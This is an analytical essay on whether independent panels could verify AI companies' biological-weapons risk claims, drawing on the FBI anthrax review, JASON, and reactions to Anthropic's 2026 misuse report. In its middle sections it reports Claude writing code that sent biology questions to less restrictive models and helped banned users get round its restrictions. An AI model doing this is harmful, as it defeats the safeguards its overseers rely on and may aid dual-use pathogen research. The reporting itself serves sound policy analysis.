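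Pollsters rarely ask about the Academies by name. The closest evidence of how each party would see them is a Harvard poll from spring 2026, in which large majorities of both parties trusted university scientists. That level of trust is a good starting point for an attester, though the question did not mention an institution that the president has attacked.

### What the 2025 study found, and what it left out

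President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for the study. The committee examined AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein, and asked what they add to what someone could do without them. It considered three kinds of misuse:

- Designing toxins. Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably stay local.
- Making an existing pathogen more dangerous. Tools might predict a few specific traits, but they lacked enough data and could not model how a virus's many parts interact.
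- Designing a new virus from scratch. No tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

In every case, someone would still have to get the design to work in a laboratory, and AI did not necessarily make that easier. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for warning signs and respond to each. For example, if someone assembled good data linking viral sequences to virulence, the two agencies would test whether models could design more virulent viruses. The Academies' announcement, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), gave about equal weight to the dangers and to the ways AI could help detect outbreaks and develop treatments.

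The third finding soon became dated. In September 2025, six months after publication, researchers including Brian Hie, who had written the committee's background paper on AI models, announced that they had used AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The new viruses could not infect people, and because they were variations on a known virus, it is debatable whether they count as designs from scratch. Even so, a committee that held its public meetings between August and October 2024 and reported the following March is too slow to vouch for a model that its developer may replace within months.

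Even when the study was new, it would not have settled Larkfield's claim. The National Academies committee excluded general chatbots, saw no classified information and did not intend its report as a threat assessment. It reviewed public science, which any specialist could check. An earlier case shows how an Academies panel handles evidence that the public cannot see.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two Democratic senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI decided that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence scientist, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and some of his colleagues thought he was innocent. The FBI had also wrongly pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a settlement of $5.8 million. The FBI therefore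 had good reason to want someone respected to confirm its science, and it asked the Academies in autumn 2008.

The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, took more than two years to complete its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The council's contract with the FBI limited the review to the science, so the council could not say whether Ivins was guilty or how much the scientific evidence mattered compared with the detectives' work.

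The FBI supplied about 9,000 pages in two boxes, with no written explanation of why its scientists had done each analysis. The same set of samples often had different code numbers in different documents, and some passages were redacted. FBI officials always replied to the committee's questions, but sometimes tersely, and they deflected some as intrusions into a criminal investigation. The committee had trouble establishing what the FBI had concluded, because what officials said in presentations differed from what the Justice Department published.

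According to CBS News' *Scientific Review Of Anthrax Probe Extended*, the committee sent the FBI its draft on 27 October 2010 so that the bureau could check it for security problems. On 3 December the FBI replied with new documents and a request to make another presentation. Publication slipped by two months. Rush Holt, the Democratic congressman whose district contained the postbox used in the attacks, suspected that the FBI was trying to steer the panel towards the answer it wanted.

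The National Academies committee that reviewed the science in the FBI's anthrax investigation concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, had not been genetically engineered, and showed no sign of an additive to make them spread more easily. But it found that the genetic link to a flask at Ivins's laboratory was "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Similar mutations could have arisen separately in another batch, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility.

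The committee also first learned from the last batch of 641 pages that investigators had found inconsistent traces of Ames-strain DNA at an overseas site linked to a terrorist group. It never saw the classified material on this finding and called for a proper review of all of it. In *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, the National Academies acknowledged that the committee could not say how secret information might have influenced the FBI's inquiry.

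The Justice Department conceded very little in its published response. It thanked the committee, emphasised the committee's praise for the new field of microbial forensics, and said the FBI had always relied on the whole investigation, not on science alone. It repeated that Ivins was the culprit. The press focused on the committee's criticism. Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011), in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, reported that the FBI had overstated its scientific evidence.

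The panel set an encouraging precedent when it criticised the FBI, which had hired it, on the point the FBI most wanted confirmed. But the FBI chose what to hand over and when, and the panel learned of one whole line of evidence only because the FBI volunteered it after reading the draft. Larkfield could treat a panel the same way. To prevent this, a contract would need to require a complete list of the tests at the start and limit the security check to identifying dangerous passages by a fixed date.

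When the review came out, the Academies put the FBI's documents in a public file, so sceptics could compare them with the committee's account. No panel could do that with transcripts that would help someone make a virus, whatever its contract said.

### Contracts, climate and the threat of debarment

Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that the Academies' National Research Council lost more than 50 federal contracts in 2025 and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Its spending fell from $205 million to $189 million, and spending on its own work, such as running committees, fell by 14%. Privately funded studies also suffered because fewer staff were available to support them.

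Trump's cuts caused only part of the National Academies' financial trouble. *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025) reports that they had already run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. They finished 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million, partly because they collected almost four times as much in members' dues. They can survive some loss of federal money, but a study that once took nine months may now take longer.

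The political threat is more serious. It began in 2025, when the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, published a 1,700-page manual on scientific evidence with a chapter on climate science. Republican state attorneys general objected. In a letter to three cabinet secretaries, the Nebraska Attorney General and others argued that people who fund climate lawsuits had paid for the chapter, that its authors had ties to the campaign for such lawsuits, and that a lawyer for climate plaintiffs had helped shape it. The chapter's authors replied that scientists and judges had reviewed it extensively, according to Scientific American.

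The judicial centre dropped the chapter, but the Academies at first refused to. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the attorneys general then suggested that agencies bar the Academies from federal funding. On 19 July 2026 Trump ordered officials to review the Academies' contracts and grants, writing in a post that taxpayers "should not be funding Climate Fraud" (quoted in Clark (2026), *Trump threatens National Academies over climate work*). Clark and Harvey (2026), in *Trump threatens National Academies with debarment. Here's what it is*, describe the order as opening a suspension and debarment investigation, the procedure for cutting off contractors who have behaved badly.

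Within three weeks the Academies had changed course. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an inquiry into how the chapter came about. Zraick's *Top Science Body Deletes Climate Chapter From Judges' Manual* (2026) reported that the Academies had taken the chapter off their website in the meantime. The Academies also hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. The debarment dispute was still going on at the end of September, when Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026) quoted the lawyer David Robbins on how a president's apparent verdict complicates such a case.

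Some of the complaint may be fair. Undeclared interests badly damaged the *Lancet* statement on the origin of COVID-19, and an institution that claims to manage conflicts of interest should investigate when someone alleges one. But the timing is bad for the Academies' reputation with both parties. Republicans may take the withdrawal as an admission, while Democrats may take it as proof that the Academies give in when the president threatens their funding. Those Democrats would then have to wonder whether the Academies would publish a warning about an American AI company that the White House wanted to protect.

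Congressional Republicans have also put pressure on the National Academies. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* reports that James Comer, chair of the House oversight committee, called another climate study a "blatant partisan act" before the Academies released it. According to AIP, Republicans on the House science committee demanded information the Academies considered confidential about a different climate committee. The Academies need that confidentiality so that members can argue freely, but the public must take a great deal on trust when an attester keeps both its deliberations and its evidence secret.

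Any body with a federal contract may also be restricted in what it can tell Congress. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed an order telling contractors to inform the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow its instructions on what to withhold. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who thinks the order is plainly unconstitutional. While it stands, if a senator wanted to question a panel about Larkfield's transcripts, the White House could tell the panel's members what to leave out, and they could lose their contracts if they refused.

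### JASON

Most members of JASON hold security clearances, so the group avoids the anthrax committee's biggest handicap. Its several dozen members spend part of each summer working on problems that government agencies bring them, and they choose new members themselves. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its sponsorship after JASON refused to add members DARPA had chosen. Another Pentagon office then took over as sponsor.

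The sponsors pay for each study through a contract with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. They can classify the report, release it or leave it unpublished, and outsiders have obtained many unclassified JASON reports only by requesting them under freedom of information law. So JASON is independent in its membership and conclusions, but has little control over whether those conclusions become public. Larkfield's public would need the sponsor to promise, before the study began, to publish at least a summary in the members' own words.

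In spring 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE that it was ending the main JASON contract. Officials cited cost and changing needs, while JASON's supporters suspected that the Pentagon's research chief no longer wanted its advice. JASON survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, gave it a temporary contract. It has since worked for other agencies, including on a 2024 study for the National Science Foundation about protecting research from foreign interference. Any administration could still deprive it of funding by not commissioning studies.

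Few Americans have heard of JASON, so it can probably persuade officials more easily than voters. A senator can receive a classified briefing, ask who the members are and question them about the method. A voter would hear that a secretive group of Pentagon advisers had examined some transcripts and found them convincing. In Lupia's model, the group would persuade her only if she had some reason to think its members knew the subject and shared her interests, and an unfamiliar name would not give her one.

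Obscurity has some advantages. Nobody holds vaccine advice against JASON. More than half the respondents in Verasight's June 2026 poll did not know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic on whether a model was safe, so a new body could still influence many people. But first impressions can be bad. The Pentagon Papers, leaked in 1971, revealed JASON's work on a barrier of electronic sensors for the Vietnam War, and protesters picketed some members' homes.

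JASON could more plausibly reach the public through intermediaries such as senators. If its members privately convinced both a Republican and a Democratic senator, the two could say so publicly, and voters would judge the senators' credibility rather than JASON's. A Republican senator and the American Medical Association corrected the death-panel rumour in a similar way. This would work only if the senators had seen enough to do more than repeat JASON's conclusion.

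### RAND, SecureBio, NTI and the International AI Safety Report

Nongovernmental groups differ considerably. RAND does most of its work for federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and employs many people with security clearances. SecureBio is a small nonprofit. The broadcaster Ted Turner and the former Democratic senator Sam Nunn founded NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, to reduce nuclear dangers, and it now also has a biology programme that brings together officials, companies and scientists. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a periodic review of research on AI's risks that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain.

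| Body | Who pays | Who controls the text | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Mostly federal agencies, with some foundation grants | RAND, although sponsors control classified work | Classified material in some projects, and developers' data by agreement |
| SecureBio | Largely foundations | SecureBio, within its agreements with developers | Models before release, when developers allow it |
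| NTI | Donors and foundations | NTI | Mainly public information |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The British government supports the staff who run it | Bengio and the writers | Mainly published research |

Only RAND and SecureBio are realistic candidates to examine Larkfield's transcripts. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* has the widest backing, since about 30 countries nominate people to its advisory panel, but it summarises what others have published. Its 2026 edition noted that several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. That was the companies' own conclusion, so the report does not add independent evidence to Anthropic's announcement.

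RAND, SecureBio and NTI have also all received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has worried about engineered pandemics and advanced AI for years. That does not mean the foundation dictates their results. But Ben would put all three in the same category as Calder, whose donors have the same worry, and would learn less from their three warnings than from one by someone with other backers.

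By the same reasoning, reassurance from these groups deserves more attention than it gets. Steph Guerra of RAND thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Someone who suspects RAND of alarmism should find her opinion more persuasive than the same opinion from an AI company.

None of the four depends on the White House as directly as the Commerce Department's testing centre does, but RAND comes closest. Its federal contracts expose it to the November order and to the kind of cuts that hit the Academies. It also has some political history on AI, because its staff helped shape Biden's 2023 order. SecureBio can publish an unwelcome result, but its weak point is access, because the developer could then decline to invite it back. An attester in that position should say publicly when a company refuses or withdraws access, so that its silence about a model does not look like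 approval.

### When doctors and states contradicted the CDC

Since 2025, medical societies have told the public to believe them instead of a federal agency, which is close to what an outside attester would have to do. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics published vaccine advice that recommended COVID-19 vaccination for children under two, although the CDC no longer recommended it for all of them. When the CDC shortened its childhood schedule in January 2026, the academy issued its own, which kept most of what the CDC had dropped. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to give joint advice, and a group of north-eastern states did much the same.

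In Annenberg's March 2026 poll, more Americans trusted the medical societies than trusted the CDC. They also said they would be more likely to accept the American Medical Association's advice than the CDC's if the two disagreed about vaccines. But people may not act as they tell a pollster they would. Many parents would have asked their own doctor, whom nearly everyone trusts, and the doctor probably followed the paediatricians' advice.

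The response of institutions is easier to trace. The main trade group for American health insurers promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine the CDC had recommended before its advisers changed the list. Several states rewrote rules that had referred only to the CDC so that they could also rely on medical societies. The societies therefore made a practical difference even for families who had never heard of the dispute. A panel on AI could have a similar effect if insurers, hospitals or large customers decided to follow its findings on Larkfield's model, whatever voters thought of the panel.

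The societies soon faced consequences for this. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had already dismissed an entire committee of vaccine advisers, which Scientific American describes as part of a purge of independent advisory groups. He responded to the paediatricians' August advice by pointing to their donations from vaccine makers. In December his department cancelled almost $12 million in grants to them, and a month later a federal judge ordered it to restore the money.

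State alliances are more easily seen as partisan. Democrats governed all four states in the western alliance, so a Republican in Texas had an obvious reason to see its advice as opposition to Trump. The paediatricians at least had members in every state. Both groups were also relying on published evidence. A doctor who doubted the CDC's new schedule could read the vaccine trials, but would have no way to check a panel's account of Larkfield's transcripts against the transcripts themselves.

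### The cryptographers' panel

Cryptography offers an example of a faster review. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to keep messages safe from quantum computers. The most important result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which raised the possibility that the replacements for today's encryption were already broken. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) almost at once. The panel found that the attack did not break the two main American standards, expected the attack to improve, and advised everyone to keep moving to the new methods. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, NIST said it too remained confident in its standards.

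The panel was useful because people were worried about what the mathematics meant for their bank, and few could work that out themselves. They didn't need experts to confirm the mathematics, since a computer had checked the proofs. The panel also predicted that the attack would get stronger, which makes its reassurance more believable, because a group that only wanted to calm people would have left that out.

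It had two advantages that Larkfield's panel would lack. First, Anthropic published the papers, so any cryptographer could catch a mistake, and the panel's members knew it. This is the verification in Lupia's model, and it gives even a stranger some reason to believe the panel. The public had no papers to check for the separate flaws that governments and companies announced that same week without releasing the details. Second, cryptographers agree on what it means to break a standard, while biologists do not yet agree on how much help to a novice is "meaningful".

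Larkfield could copy the speed and the division of labour. A standing group of virologists, biosafety specialists and statisticians, with clearances and agreements already in place, could examine a model in weeks. It could then publish a short answer to one plain question, such as whether the model makes a laboratory attack possible for people who could not have managed one before.

### Do outsiders escape party politics?

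Supporters of outside panels can point out that both parties like independent experts in the abstract and that most Republicans still trust university scientists. Sceptics reply that a panel stops looking independent once it contradicts the president. The experiences of the Academies and the paediatricians support the sceptics. Neither group campaigned for a candidate, but Republicans attacked the motives and funding of both after they disagreed with the administration.

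Randy Schekman, who chairs a current Academies study, told Zhang that the leadership had kept a low profile to avoid provoking the administration, and that it had made no difference. But more than a thousand Academies members signed an open letter to Congress objecting to the dismissal of the National Science Foundation's board, according to AIP. Experiments suggest that political statements by scientists reduce their credibility with people who oppose their politics.

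The anthrax review shows that a panel can contradict the government without being seen as partisan. The committee embarrassed the FBI, but the case had run through both Republican and Democratic administrations, and neither party had much stake in the strength of a genetic test. Climate and vaccines were already partisan subjects when the Academies and the paediatricians spoke. AI biorisk is still closer to anthrax than to climate in this respect, so both parties might listen to a panel that reported in the next year or two. That will become less likely if the White House publicly commits to the view that American models are safe.

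If the administration has declared a model safe, labeling an outside panel anti-Trump would weaken the panel's warnings more than its reassurances. Suppose the model is Larkfield's, and a Republican thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If she thinks the panel is neutral, she might expect a warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. A warning would then raise her estimate to 67%, and reassurance would lower it to 5%. If she thinks the panel opposes Trump by reflex, she might still expect a warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous, but also 60% of the time if it were safe. A warning would then raise her estimate only to 25%, while reassurance would still lower it to 11%.

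No poll has yet measured how the summer's attacks affected Republicans' opinion of the Academies. The Harvard poll was taken before them. By then the paediatricians had been fighting Kennedy for more than half a year, but Republicans as a group had not turned against university scientists or doctors. So the sceptics may be overestimating how many voters follow these quarrels. Donors, appropriators and agency heads do follow them, and they decide whether the panel can afford its next study.

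Critics find it harder to call a panel partisan if they helped to choose it. Before anyone tested Larkfield's model, Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress could each name some of the panel's members. They could also agree at that stage on the question and the threshold, and put the money for the whole study in an account that no agency could freeze. The Academies' rules don't allow quite this, because the Academies choose their own committees to keep politicians out. That principle served them well when both parties respected the result. A panel on hidden evidence about AI may have to accept some political involvement before anyone knows the answer, to prevent politics from taking over later.

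## How AI biorisk announcements have been received

Developers have made several claims about AI and biological weapons since 2023, and politicians, biologists and journalists have had to decide how much to believe. No panel that both parties helped to choose has yet examined such a claim.

### A warning to the Senate

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity specialists. Amodei said models could already supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably, but did not say which.

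The senators could not check Amodei's warning, yet leading members of both parties took it seriously. Two months later the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed licensing the developers of powerful models, though the warning was only one of their reasons. In January 2024 RAND reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did not do significantly better with chatbots than with the internet alone. This did not contradict Amodei, whose forecast was about later models, but it gave sceptics evidence to cite.

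### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards 22 months after the testimony. It called this a precaution and said the new measures focused narrowly on certain weapons tasks. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more alarmed in an interview reproduced by Longterm Wiki. He said someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

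Neither company published enough of its tests for outsiders to check these judgements, but some independent evidence supported them. Epoch AI describes a set of difficult virology questions on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Brent and McKelvey went further than either company, arguing from conversations with three models from 2024 that those models already gave accurate instructions. They thought flawed safety tests were making people too calm.

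Leading Republicans had the opposite complaint. In February 2025 Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. The investor Reid Hoffman, who told Fortune (2025) that his firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

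Yet the administration did not deny the danger. Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His officials could believe that AI might help someone make a weapon and still doubt Anthropic's reasons for mentioning it.

### When scientists raised the alarm

In April 2026 scientists gave the New York Times more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had offered dangerous biological guidance. One was Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who co-founded SecureBio and has advised Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. He then put the unassembled ingredients in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that the scientists worried about giving attackers a road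 map but hoped publicity would make companies improve their products.

This time OpenAI played the danger down, saying that one example, about a weather balloon, did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm" (Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*). If AI companies simply wanted to frighten people, OpenAI should have welcomed the story. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to deny that its product was unsafe, so its denial is weak evidence about whether the weather balloon example was dangerous.

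Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly warned Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to create (Quiroz, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Agreement among rivals would normally make a claim more credible, but not to anyone who thinks all large AI companies would gain from regulation.

### The five cases of September 2026

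On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a 154-page report mostly about hacking, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. It also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

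| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military institute | Later edited research documents and wrote code that sent biology questions to less restrictive models | Blocked the grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Gave mostly clerical help with data and study design, over thousands of messages | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
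| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers among the aims | Helped to develop both | Barely interfered |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | Barely interfered |

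Anthropic said the cases showed that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" were getting round its controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses. It did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence that Claude was making a biological threat imminent. In a separate 30-day check of activity linked to adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

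These claims are easy to confuse with Anthropic's other statements about uplift. The 2025 safeguards were aimed mainly at novices, and Anthropic now said that its 2025 models had been well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could no longer give that assurance about current models. Elsewhere, Anthropic has said that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", but none of the five cases involved Fable 5.

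Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and some details of the germs and techniques. It said that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a reasonable concern, separate from keeping weapons instructions secret, but the omissions left outside specialists without the facts they most needed.

### What outsiders could confirm

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez reviewed Anthropic's report before publication. Weber ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under Obama. Monarez, a microbiologist, oversaw a biosecurity review under Obama and briefly led the CDC in 2025, before the Trump administration dismissed her. Volz does not say whether they also read the conversations behind the report.

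Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, although Anthropic had said it did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon. Monarez said the cases supported concerns that "bad actors" were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

Anthropic said it shared its findings from the chikungunya case with government authorities, so some officials should have been able to compare them with secret intelligence. No government agency appears to have publicly confirmed or denied any of the biology cases. Officials may have been protecting an investigation or may have had nothing to add, so their silence is little help in judging Anthropic's account.

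Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, was much more doubtful than Weber. He told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that it was impossible to determine whether or how the research was connected to a weapons programme. The germs Anthropic described cause disease naturally, so scientists have good reasons to study them, and the American military also funds research on infections that threaten its troops. Someone who disguises their location could be doing secret weapons work, or could be an ambitious scientist who wants the best software.

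Koblentz said he would look at the researchers' publications, their institution and its funding, and any other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Anthropic had withheld most of this information. A verifier who knew the names could have checked it and published a conclusion without identifying anyone.

His objection can be put in Ben's terms. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that a weapons programme was using Claude. Because many scientists in blocked countries study dangerous germs, he thinks Anthropic would have a 60% chance of finding five cases like these even if no weapons programme was using Claude, and a 90% chance if one was. Even if Ben believed the whole report, it would raise his estimate only to 27%.

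### How the claim changed in the retelling

Some readers thought the cases proved more than Anthropic had claimed. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina introduced them as evidence that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons". McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 projects from the 30-day check as potentially concerning.

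Gounder, a doctor who writes about public health, quoted Koblentz's doubts at length but got one case nearly backwards. She wrote that the orthopoxvirus application was for altering the viruses to better evade immune defences. Anthropic had said the applicant planned to delete a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus in mice, though the knowledge could also help someone strengthen a virus.

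Both progressive and conservative outlets made these mistakes. The progressive site Common Dreams and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* both reported that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of malicious intent. Fox's headline also mentioned Iran, but the Iranian cases in Anthropic's report were about surveillance, hacking and American naval forces, not biology. The white paper on Iraq's weapons lost its caveats in a similar way, but this time anyone could read Anthropic's full report and notice.

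### What politicians did with it

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, accepted Anthropic's report and used it to argue for regulation. He complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". He and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and the report supported his position, so his acceptance is weak evidence that it persuaded anyone. Common Dreams also cites a poll in which 68% of likely voters supported the proposal, but the pollster published that result the day before the report.

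Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins made a similar case for regulation without claiming to know what the scientists intended. He credited Anthropic for catching and publishing the attempts, but objected that it did both voluntarily. His argument holds even if all five scientists were working on vaccines, because the next scientist to make such an attempt might not be.

No leading Republican appears to have responded publicly to the biology cases. Hawley, who had heard Amodei's warning in 2023, was focused on OpenAI that week. In a letter of 9 September, he accused the company of having "redacted many important details" about a July security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026)). Sacks thinks AI companies exaggerate danger, while Hawley suspected OpenAI of hiding it. Republicans who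 agree with Hawley could believe a developer's warnings but give its reassurances no weight.

### Regulation, publicity and the share sale

Sacks left the White House but kept repeating his accusation, most recently in August 2026 (Fortune (2026)). The accusation has a clear logic, because safety rules cost money and a company the size of Anthropic can afford them more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic also ended its biology section by recommending checks on users' identities and institutions, and special access programmes for trusted scientists. It was already moving towards these measures, so rules requiring them might cost it less than they would cost its competitors.

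Other critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising its models to investors. In the same fortnight in June, Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a global slowdown in AI development, released new models and filed to sell shares (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Jetelina wondered whether the wider talk of doom was a ploy to raise Anthropic's value and guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle". *Anthropic’s Wet Lab Raises Questions as AI Safety Warnings Mount* (Eastman, 2026), on a conservative blog, and *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026), in a left-leaning magazine, raised questions about Anthropic's safety in connection with its planned share sale.

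The usual reply is that warnings hurt the company that issues them. Limits on biology questions have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, according to Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, and some of them could take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's warnings also fed its quarrel with an administration that removed a CAISI director who had worked at the company. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who co-hosts a podcast with Sacks, thought that an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction could make the share sale fail (Duprey (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya*), which conflicts with Sacks's view that frightening people is good for Anthropic's business.

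Investors did not seem to mind warnings about AI risk. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found them untroubled in September. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Nobody knows whether the warnings raised or lowered the price.

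The prospectus is a poor test of Anthropic's sincerity. Securities law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and a company is more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk than for overstating one. Anthropic would therefore have had reason to mention existential risk whether or not its executives worried about it.

Admissions of failure are better evidence than general warnings. In the September report, Anthropic disclosed that the operator behind the chikungunya case had regained access within days of being banned, and that Claude had then written much of the code that helped users avoid its restrictions. A month earlier, it had admitted that its bioweapon filters were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A company that only wanted to look powerful and responsible could have left out these failures.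 The admissions are good reasons to believe that the events happened, but they cannot show what the scientists intended.

### Party, expertise and opinion of the company

Party explains surprisingly little of the reaction. Conservative and progressive outlets covered the five cases in much the same way, even though a Democrat made the most prominent political use of the September report and a Republican adviser made the best-known accusation against the company. But a few outlets cannot represent all the coverage, since Ground News' *Anthropic Blocks Scientists Tied to States in AI-Assisted Pathogen Research* counted 119 articles. Coverage might have divided more sharply if leading Republicans had attacked the report.

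Experts on biological weapons also disagreed. Weber saw weapons developers in the cases, while Koblentz thought that conclusion would be a leap. Anthropic gave Weber the report before publication and may have chosen reviewers who already shared its concern. Another AI and biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round a geographical block, but would not be named because of the political sensitivities. If other sceptics were also unwilling to be named, specialists would have seemed more alarmed in the public debate than they were.

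People's opinion of Anthropic seems to be the best predictor of what they thought of its motives, but it does not predict whether they believe AI is dangerous. In November, Nobel and Turing prize winners and Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Some people distrust the company because they think it exaggerates the danger, and others because they think it adds to the danger. A neutral verifier could assure both groups that the five cases were real, though it would not settle their argument about Anthropic.

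These reactions are a poor guide to wider public opinion. Journalists chose most of the commentators, and no poll appears to have asked Americans or Britons whether they believed the five cases. Two days before the report, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so people may have been reacting to his resignation as well as the report.

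No one heard the same claim from two different sources. In April, the scientists accused companies of giving dangerous help. In September, Anthropic presented different evidence and mostly described misuse it had caught. If the CDC or UK AISI had published the same five cases, Koblentz would probably have raised the same objections, but Sacks could not have made the same accusation.
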